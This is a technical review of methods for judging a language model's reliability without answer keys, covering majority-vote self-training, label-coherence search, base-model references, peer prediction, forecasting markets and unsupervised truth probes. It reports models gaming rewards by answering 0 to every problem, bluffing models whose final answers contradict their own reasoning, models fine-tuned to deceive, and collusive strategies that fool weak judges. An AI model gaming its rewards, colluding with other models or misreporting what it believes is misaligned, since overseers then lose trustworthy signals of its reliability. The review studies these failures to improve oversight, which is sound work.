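Before training, the accuracy of a single sample depends on how often the right answer appears among the minority answers. After training, a single sample is as accurate as the old majority vote, but the model agrees with itself equally on questions where its samples used to agree and questions where they used to be split. Training has erased the differences in vote share, which were the useful information about the model's reliability.

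Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with itself on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, which also served as the test. Its accuracy stayed high, but by the end it gave the same answer every time it attempted nearly any given problem. In a study by He, Zuo and colleagues, a small model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a closely related reward for low uncertainty. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

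### How the training collapses

Longer training also reduces accuracy. On DAPO, the accuracy of Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model's reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because the model is rewarded when its answers to a problem agree with each other.

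*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model trained by majority vote on science questions. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, the model worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel. All its samples ended in 0, so they all earned full reward. Like the bluffing models described earlier, this model could still produce the right answer in its reasoning but no longer gave it as its final answer.

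Careful tuning delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. He, Zuo and colleagues varied four training settings across five rewards based on a model's certainty or its agreement with itself, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Their most stable majority-vote setup lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Voting is also least reliable on the hardest problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) found that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder problems. After majority-vote training, their smallest mathematics model correctly answered 95% of the easiest problems in a standard test but only 47% of the hardest. If training had made its answers nearly unanimous by then, as the theory predicts, its confidence would have been about as high on the hardest problems as on the others.

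Researchers have found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse, and most need some outside check or apply only to easier questions:

- Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by watching accuracy on 1% of DAPO, but that requires correct answers for about 170 problems.
- They also trained on the third of the problems with the strongest initial majorities. This needs no answers and greatly delayed the collapse, but it leaves out the problems on which the model is least sure.
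- *Co-rewarding*, a method that also takes votes on reworded versions of each question, kept its voting accuracy stable on three models where plain voting declined sharply, as *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports. In principle, a model that always answered 0 would still earn full reward.
- Liao and colleagues had a second model turn each solution into a short program and run it. A solution whose answer the program confirmed got five votes instead of one. This raised their smallest mathematics model's accuracy on a hard competition from 15.8% to 20.8%.

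On logic puzzles, plain majority voting lowered accuracy from 52% to 49%, while voting with a logic checker raised it to 79%. But if a program can check the answer to a question, the overseer has ground truth for it.

### Why wrong votes can still teach right answers

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training a model on its own majority vote can correct wrong majorities, so it does more than strengthen existing preferences. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on 500 problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on about a quarter of the problems, and on 66 of the 134 hardest. After 20 steps, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling would produce by chance.

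Their explanation, published in October 2026, starts from how a training step works. Each problem in a batch contributes a gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would most increase the reward on that problem. The optimizer adds the gradients and makes one change to the parameters, which all problems share. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem. Wrong labels do harm mainly if many of them push the model in the same direction.

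Wilson and colleagues measure this harm by R, the size of the sideways part of the batch update relative to the update that correct labels would give. If a wrong label's error is about as large as a typical gradient, then

R² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] ÷ [1 + (B − 1)ρ],

where B is the number of problems in the batch, ε is the share with wrong labels, ρ is the average alignment between correct gradients, and ρₑ is the average alignment between errors. Take 30% wrong labels and ρ = 0.02, which is close to what they measured:

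| Problems in batch | R if errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | R if errors are as aligned as the correct gradients (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Errors cancel out in a large batch only if they are unrelated to each other. In five models, the errors from majority voting were nearly unrelated, and the expected update pointed in the same direction as the update from training on correct answers, within measurement precision.

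A further test compared random label errors with systematic ones. Flipping 20% of the correct labels at random left the direction of the expected update unchanged. The test then flipped the same share by a rule that took the reward from the longest right answers and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. This cut the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction from about 1 to 0.29. When the rule flipped 30% of the labels, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

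This account also helps explain the collapse, because answering 0 to every problem is an error shared by the whole batch. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, fewer than the 37 to 50 at which Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal starts to dominate. That estimate comes from a different model, however. The two groups disagree about using labels from the original, frozen model as a remedy. Shafayat and colleagues found that these labels kept training stable and worked about as well, but Wilson and colleagues found that they delivered far less of the correct update.

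Although the individual updates were similar, the final models differed. Over 20 steps, the accuracy of the majority answer on the 500 test problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct labels. Voting also put increasing weight on wrong majorities. On the training problems, the share of samples that agreed with the majority exceeded the share that were right by 9 points at first and by 15 points later. With correct labels, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points. The runs were short and used one model. Errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

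Even if a vote among the model's own answers worked exactly like an answer key, it would not be enough for calibration, because training only on correctness causes overconfidence.

### Labels that predict one another

Majority voting treats each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for labels that fit together across a whole dataset. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and marks each one true or false. It scores a set of labels D by

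U(D) = α × Σ log P(label i | claim i and all the other labeled claims) − number of contradictions.

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when a pretrained model would assign high probability to each claim's label, given all the other labeled claims as examples. The weight α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to avoiding contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true.

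Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim, favoring unlabeled ones that are logically connected to claims with labels.
3. Show the model the other labeled claims and give the new claim the label it finds more likely.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labeling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
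5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it only with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T decreases over time. Accepting some losses early on helps the search escape from poor sets of labels.
6. Repeat until the claims have labels, then fine-tune the model on them.

In the tests, each label took about two to four rounds.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of contradictory claims. In one pair, the claims are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. The ban on contradictions requires one claim in each pair to be true and the other false, but it would allow "lying is more harmless" to be the true one. The model's existing understanding of "harmless" counts against that labeling, because it makes honesty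 and correct code the more predictable choices.

The table compares the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on different labels. The reference labels are correct answers, except for helpfulness, where they are judgments by individual people.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
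| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The blog task comes closest to a question beyond the overseer's competence, because people got only 60% right. On that task, ICM came within a point of training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

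ICM can only find concepts the model already has. Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. ICM's labels were no better than chance. In another test, they replaced ICM's labels with correct labels that had enough random errors added to match ICM's accuracy, and the models did substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels, including its mistakes, fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, what ICM finds is closer to the model's beliefs than to the truth.

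Wen and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, and ICM's labels would probably be poor targets for training confidence. If an overseer used them as the outcome y in a Brier-score reward, the model could earn close to the best reward by stating nearly 0% or 100% every time, because the search favors labels that the model can predict. If 91% of the labels were right, the model would also state near-certainty in the 9% that were wrong.

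### Coherence as regularization

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set, predicting each answer from those before it. ICM's score is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others.

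In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular on fries, each at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose mustard and ketchup together. Picking the most likely answer to each question separately therefore gives mustard and ketchup, while the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both.

A coherent set of answers is also a short one to describe. An efficient code needs about log₂(1/probability) bits, or 1.7 bits for the mayonnaise pair and 2.5 for mustard and ketchup. This links coherence to regularization, the standard practice of penalizing complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't simply memorize its examples. If someone has correct answers to N randomly chosen questions, then with probability 1 − δ a set of answers that takes L bits to describe has an accuracy on all questions within

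√( (2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) ÷ 2N )

of its accuracy on those N. With 1,000 known answers and 95% certainty, the margin is 23 points for a 50-bit set and 71 points for a 500-bit set.

The correct answers must also have a short description, and whether they do depends on the pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues prove that their accuracy guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers. Self-improvement should succeed under this condition. A model trained on a lot of mostly accurate text about a subject probably meets it for that subject, but nobody can verify that it does on an unsolved question.

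The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a worst-case lower bound, and Qiu and colleagues say they have not compared coherence with other regularizers in practice. It also assumes some known answers, and the margin above grows without limit as N approaches zero. They argue that methods without known answers succeed because pretraining has already supplied those answers, but the formal version of this argument is a conjecture.

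They also respond to the objection that the most coherent view may be false, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that a pretrained model gives low probability to claims that contradict its training text. This works against unusual errors but not against mistakes that the text repeats. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether the available evidence picks out a single best view.

Experiments by Qiu and colleagues support a modest version of the theory. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems, and a much weaker model judged them. The judge found the deceptive solutions more probable when it assessed each one separately, but the honest ones scored higher on how much related solutions helped to predict one another. In another experiment, a small model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in light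 of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but the average run had peaked at 46% about halfway through, and stopping at the peak would have required knowing some of the answers.

### Turning disagreement into a probability

An overseer can also leave the model's answers alone and use disagreement among them only to estimate confidence. Researchers have proposed several measures, many of them originally as training rewards:

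| Measure | How it works | Does its scale need labeled answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Share of samples that give the most common answer, grouping answers with the same meaning if they are free text | Not to get a number between 0 and 1, but to show that 80% agreement means 80% accuracy |
| Entropy of the answers | How widely the samples spread over different answers, with 0 for full agreement | Yes |
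| Word-level certainty | How concentrated the model's probabilities are at each word it writes | Yes |
| Consistency of the reasoning | Share of reasoning steps at which the model already favors its final answer over the others it has sampled | Yes, because it counts steps and does not give a chance of being right |

The entropy of the answers is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of samples giving answer i. If ten samples split 8 to 2, H is 0.72 bits. If they split 8, 1 and 1, H is 0.92 bits, although the top answer's vote share is 80% in both cases. Entropy therefore reflects how the remaining answers are split, which the vote share does not, but the formula doesn't convert 0.92 bits into a chance of being right.

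Word-level certainty reflects both a model's doubt about a claim and its doubt about how to word it. It also fails badly as a reward. In experiments by He, Zuo and colleagues, a model rewarded for the total probability of its text wrote answers that were too short, and models rewarded for low entropy at each word filled their answers with repetition.

The reasoning-based measure comes from *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which found that correct solutions tend to settle on their final answer early, while wrong ones keep shifting between answers for longer. With this measure and a bonus for exploration as the reward, a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, close to the 51.8% it reached with correct labels. But this paper, too, reports accuracy and not calibration.

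To estimate accuracy from agreement, an overseer can group checkable questions by vote share or entropy and record how often the model is right in each group. The samples should come from before any majority-vote training, which would push all the vote shares toward 100%. Applying these accuracy rates to uncheckable questions assumes that the same level of agreement means the same accuracy there. Wrong majorities are more common on harder problems, so the assumption holds only if agreement falls by an amount that matches the drop in accuracy.

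Self-agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, and it tracks correctness only as long as the model's mistakes are scattered. Drawing more samples does not test whether they are. Going from ten samples to 1,000 reduces the standard error of an 80% vote share from about 13 points to about 1, but this only gives a more precise estimate of the model's own distribution of answers. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the rest of its answers evenly over six different mistakes. The right answer wins with a 40% share. On another question, the model is again right 40% of the time, but its other answers all repeat one popular misconception. The misconception wins with a 60% share, so by vote share it looks more trustworthy than the right answer to the first question.

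## Can a second model or forecaster replace the answer key?

If a model repeats the same misconception in every sample, comparing its samples won't expose the error, but comparing them with answers from a second model that has different weaknesses might. Kong and colleagues worked out the conditions under which comparing two models is guaranteed to improve one of them, even though nobody knows the right answers.

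### When two models cannot both be calibrated

In their example, two models estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The primary model, which the overseer wants to correct, gives 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half. The reference, a weaker model that the overseer assumes is calibrated, always gives 50%. Investments would double in 40% of cases if the primary model were calibrated and in 50% if the reference were, so the two models can't both be calibrated. A bettor could profit by trading tickets that pay $1 if an investment doubles, buying them from the primary model at an average of 40 cents and selling them to the reference at 50.

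Two models are mutually calibrated if some possible pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. Kong and colleagues prove that a correction guaranteed to improve the primary model exists exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated. If they are, the primary model may already be calibrated, in which case any change to its probabilities would worsen its expected score.

Their method has four steps:

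1. Put the same questions to both models and record each pair of reports. No answers are needed.
2. Find every way of changing the primary model's probabilities that would be correct in some world where the reference is calibrated.
3. Choose the smallest such change, with distance measured by the scoring rule in use. This step is called projection.
4. Apply the change to the primary model's later reports, without consulting the reference again.

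In the example, the two corrected probabilities must average 50%. The nearest pair to 10% and 70% is 20% and 80%. Let a and b be the real rates in the two halves. The expected Brier loss falls by

½[(0.1 − a)² + (0.7 − b)²] − ½[(0.2 − a)² + (0.8 − b)²] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09.

Since the reference is calibrated, a + b = 1, so the gain is 0.01 whatever a and b are. This gain is guaranteed but small. If the primary model has the halves backwards, and the real rates are 90% and 10%, the correction only lowers its loss from 0.59 to 0.58.

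The new information in this method comes from the reference. The earlier model gives 70% to each of 1,000 unsolved answers. If the reference also gives 70% to each, the method changes nothing. If the reference gives 50% to each, the method moves every probability to 50%, and the only justification for this change is the assumption that the reference is calibrated.

### Base models as references

Post-training tends to make models overconfident, so a model's own base version is a natural reference for calibration. Kong and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with three families of eight-billion-parameter models. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of exam questions, the base models were about five points less accurate than the post-trained ones but much better calibrated. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on that test and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday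 knowledge. The last column gives the ECE after a standard correction for overconfidence that uses correct answers.

| Model and test | Base | Post-trained | Corrected by projection | Average of both models' confidence | Corrected using answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, exams | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1, exams | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3, exams | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
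| Qwen3, everyday knowledge | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1, everyday knowledge | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.061 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 3, everyday knowledge | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.111 |

Projection cut the ECE by more than 40% in every case and left accuracy almost unchanged. In three of the six cases it did better than the correction that used answers. But a much cruder method, keeping the post-trained model's answer and averaging the two models' confidence in their answers, did as well as projection or better in five of the six. Projection still has some advantages, because averaging requires running the base model on every new question and has no guarantee. The comparison suggests that most of the benefit comes from having a good reference rather than from how the method uses it.

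An overseer can make a reference that is certain to be calibrated, even on questions that nobody can answer, by randomly shuffling the four options of a multiple-choice question and giving each position a probability of 25%. The reference is calibrated because the right option lands in each position 25% of the time. Kong and colleagues tested such a reference, and it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.02 at most. A more informative reference helps a lot, but the overseer has to take its calibration on trust.

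### How good does the reference have to be?

This is the main objection to using the method on uncheckable questions. The base models' low calibration errors come from tests with answer keys, and nobody can measure them on questions without one. Kong and colleagues reply with a version of the theorem for imperfect references. The improvement is at least

A − B√ε,

where A is the guaranteed gain with a perfect reference, B measures the size of the correction, and ε is the reference's average calibration error, added up over all possible outcomes.

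The bound is very cautious. In the investment example, A is 0.01 and B is about 0.14, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if ε is below 0.005, which means the real rate must be within a quarter of a percentage point of the reference's 50%. In fact, the correction helps whenever the reference is closer to the real rate than the primary model's average of 40% is. If investments double at a rate m, the gain is 0.2m − 0.09, which is positive when m is above 45%. If the real rate is 40%, the correction raises the expected loss by 0.01.

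An overseer can therefore use the theorem to work out how much error the method can tolerate, but not how much error the reference has. Kong and colleagues suggest relying on knowledge of the model family or checking a small labeled sample. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, fewer than 200 labeled questions were enough to confirm that the base model was the better calibrated of the two. The ninth, Ministral on everyday knowledge, took 750. Checking a labeled sample does not help with questions beyond human competence.

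### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

An overseer can try to replace a trusted reference with incentives for several models to be honest with one another. Rewarding them for agreeing, the obvious method, discourages each model from using knowledge the others lack. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players earn points for labeling a picture with the same word. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

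The same thing can happen with judgments of truth. Suppose 10% of a set of claims are true, and two models each judge a claim correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. When one model judges a claim true, the other agrees only 38% of the time, because most of the claims are false. A reward for agreement would teach the model to answer "false".

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, instead rewards an answer for making the other model's answer easier to predict. One version of the reward is

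ln( P(other's answer, given this answer) ÷ P(other's answer) ).

In the example, the other model answers "true" 26% of the time overall and 38% of the time when the first model has honestly answered "true". The table shows the average rewards for a model that has concluded a claim is true.

| It answers | Chance of agreement | Peer prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (honest) | 38% | 0.037 |
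| "False" | 62% | −0.036 |

The honest answer now pays more, even though the other model will probably disagree with it.

To compute this reward, the overseer has to know how honest answers are related. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids this requirement by asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of people give an answer and the group's average prediction was 20%, each person who gave it receives a reward of ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41, plus a separate reward for accurate predictions. Answering honestly raises a person's expected reward because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do.

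These schemes guarantee honesty only under the strong assumptions that all participants maximize expected reward and share the same beliefs about how their answers are related. Even then, honesty is just an equilibrium, meaning it is each participant's best strategy if the others are honest too.

There can be other equilibria. In the example, suppose the overseer computes rewards from the relation between honest answers, and both models write "true" every time. Each earns ln(0.385/0.26) ≈ 0.39 per claim, while honest models average 0.013. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) explains that the usual remedy is to estimate the relation from the participants' actual answers to many questions. A model that always gives the same answer then earns nothing, because its answer doesn't help predict the other model's. But two models that both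 reverse all their answers would still predict each other as well as honest models do, and would earn as much.

Two models can also be honest and still give the same wrong answer. If both learned a misconception from the same text, each one's report of it will help predict the other's.

### A tiny model as the judge

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several participant models answer a question and give their reasoning. A separate model, the expert, computes the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the increase in log probability. The expert doesn't have to judge which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

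For their training experiment, they made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 false answers. They collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and formed 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Training the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring ones recovered most of its lost accuracy. The expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training, and had not been fine-tuned. Its scores worked better than the direct verdicts of a judge with seven billion parameters.

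The training repaired a model that someone had deliberately made worse, so the result does not show that peer prediction can raise a model above its original accuracy. Qiu and colleagues note that the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model.

Qiu and colleagues found that, surprisingly, peer prediction detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies more on witnesses than one who can work out the case alone, so honest testimony helps the weak juror more and false testimony does more harm.

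A stronger expert can even make the scores misleading. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether individual answers were right.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The correlations are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome. Still, peer prediction has the advantage only with small experts, and the best result in the table comes from the largest judge. Peer prediction's results also vary with the models used. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of one three-billion-parameter model, a 0.36-billion-parameter expert gave the honest copy the higher score on 80% of questions. With a three-billion-parameter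 expert and seven-billion-parameter participants from the same family, the honest copy scored higher on only 44% of questions, less often than chance.

The results also depend on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. So an overseer would have to know in advance whether the method works for a given kind of question.

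Collusion is another danger. A seven-billion-parameter expert rewarded the honest participants when one of the four was deceptive, but rewarded the deceptive ones when there were two or three. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed when three were deceptive. This matters for training because an overseer who trains several copies of one model should expect them to develop the same habits.

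Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately the best strategy for participants with different beliefs, provided that there are many participants and experts drawn from the same varied population. Suppose there are four possible answers, one answer can change the probability of another by at most a factor of 2.7, and participants' beliefs differ by at most the same factor. By their formula, about 1,500 participants and as many experts are enough to be 95% certain that the possible gain from lying is below 0.1. Fewer may be enough, but the training experiment used four participants and one expert.

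A peer prediction score ranks answers but is not a probability. To convert it into confidence, an overseer would need questions with checkable answers, as with vote shares.

### Forecasting other forecasters

Other schemes reward stated probabilities directly. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for getting forecasts on policy questions that never resolve, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent. The method splits people with strong forecasting records into two independent groups and rewards each person according to how close her forecast comes to the other group's median. If she believes the other group's members are careful and well informed, her best guess at their median should also be her best guess at the truth.

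But the groups can also agree on a different answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize if their numbers match. They could all write 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing her number alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, and expects others who work hard to reach the same number, only the last outcome is stable.

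The method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore evidence that the other group may not have. Karger and colleagues answer that large groups seldom miss anything useful. If each member of a group of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The assumption of independence is doubtful for language models trained on similar text, because they may miss the same evidence.

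One study tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, using questions whose answers later became known. People paid to match a team of superforecasters were as accurate as people paid by a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. This is good evidence that the reward produces effort. It is weaker evidence for the full method because, as Lehmann points out, participants were predicting a separate expert team and not one another. They may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth and tried to predict the truth instead.

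In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The groups' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. Convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method rewards forecasters for converging. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for risks to human survival, where ordinary scoring has the added problem that nobody could collect a reward after the catastrophe.

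As with a reward based on an overseer's verdict, the best policy is to give the answer that others are likely to give. If the other forecasters are all overconfident, a model that predicts their answers accurately will be overconfident too.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues try to make the comparison more informative by scoring each forecast against a later one that draws on more evidence. Forecasters enter a market one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds her own information and states a probability. After every forecast, the market closes with some small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives

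r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

where q is her forecast, q₀ is the one before it and r is the final forecast. If she moves the market from 50% to 70% and it closes at 80%, she earns 0.17. If it closes at 50%, she loses 0.09. If everyone simply repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything from the formula.

A forecaster could try to profit by misleading the people who come after her. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough later forecasters bring independent evidence, because their evidence outweighs her influence on the final price. By their formula, if each person's private clue is right 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters are enough to bring her expectation of the final price within one percentage point of her own belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

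The proof requires that, once the true answer is given, one person's clue gives no further information about another's. Language models fit this condition poorly. A market of 149 copies of one model, all working from the same text, may contain little more evidence than a single copy, and a shared misconception would move the price to the wrong value and reward every forecaster who moved it there. Giving each copy different documents or tools would help, but the overseer cannot confirm independence when the answer is unknown. Srinivasan and colleagues present the market as theory and leave experiments to later work.

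Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding people's honesty without ground truth and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. A major reason is that people often don't understand how the rewards work. Reinforcement learning may avoid that problem, since a reward can shape a model that doesn't understand it. For the same reason, training could find collusive strategies that people overlook.

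Lehmann also describes a simpler option for questions that can be resolved but take a lot of resources to resolve. An overseer can pick a few at random after the model has answered and score only those. If she resolves 5% of them, the expected reward is 5% of what it would be with a full answer key, and the model still does best by stating the real probability. The model must not be able to tell which questions she will pick, and every question must have some chance of being resolved.

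## Can uncertainty be read from a model's internal activity without labels?

The methods in the last three sections compare what models write, but a model's internal activity can contain information that is missing from its text. In the bluffing experiments described earlier, the collapsed models gave wrong verdicts while a probe on their activations could still separate the true cases from the false ones. An overseer with access to a model's internals might therefore be able to read its uncertainty from them, but it is hard to find the right signal without labels (correct answers attached to examples).

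### Probes and truth directions

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192 numbers, so it marks a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

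s = θ·x + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Here x is the list of activations, θ the list of weights and b a constant. A score s of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The weights define a direction in activation space, and p rises as the activations move along it. If true statements lie further along this direction than false ones, it is a truth direction.

Finding such a direction is routine when labels are available. A researcher collects true and false statements and fits θ and b so that p is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. The usual fitting method, logistic regression, minimizes the log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so p is a reasonable estimate of the probability that a statement is true, at least for statements like those in the training set. Without labels, the researcher needs another way to choose the direction.

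### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, select it using the fact that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
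2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this normalization, the easiest difference to find would be the final word.
4. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's values for the two texts. Search for the θ and b that give the lowest average loss, where the loss for one pair is (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
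5. To answer a question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. A result above 0.5 counts as "yes".

The loss has two terms. The consistency term is zero when the two values add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term penalizes that.

The loss is the same if the probe gives the high value to the false statement in every pair, so someone has to determine which side of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used labels for this in their tests, choosing whichever side gave the higher accuracy. They note that conjunctions could in principle settle it without labels. "A and B" is true less often than A alone, so the side with more conjunctions should be the false one.

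Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. The most promising result came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80% to 71%, but CCS still got 84% right from its activations.

Later comparisons were less favorable to CCS. Wen and colleagues tested it against their own label-free method, which searches for labels that predict one another. CCS was right on 67% of mathematics solutions and their method on 77%. On answers involving common misconceptions, CCS was right on 63% and their method on 91%. The CCS scores came from its best layer and the better of the two ways to label its sides true and false, which gave it an advantage because identifying either requires labels.

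### Why the probe's values are not probabilities

The confidence term works against calibration. If a probe's two values add up to 1, the consistency term is zero and the loss is the square of the smaller value. Take a group of claims of which 70% are true, and suppose that nothing in the model's activations separates the true ones from the rest. The honest value for each claim is 0.7. The table compares the CCS loss with the average Brier score:

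| Value for the claim and its opposite | CCS loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.29 |

The Brier score is best at a probability of 0.7, while the CCS loss keeps falling as the probe gets closer to certainty. The loss would fall in the same way if only 30% of the claims were true, because its formula doesn't include outcomes.

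Training can lower this loss by simply increasing the weights. If the two texts in a pair have scores of 1 and −1, the probe's values are 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying the weights by five gives scores of 5 and −5 and values of 0.993 and 0.007. The probe's answers stay the same, but the pair's loss falls from 0.07 to almost zero. Only pairs whose two scores have the same sign limit this growth, because larger weights make their values more inconsistent. The probe's confidence therefore depends on how cleanly it splits the pairs, whether or not it splits them by truth.

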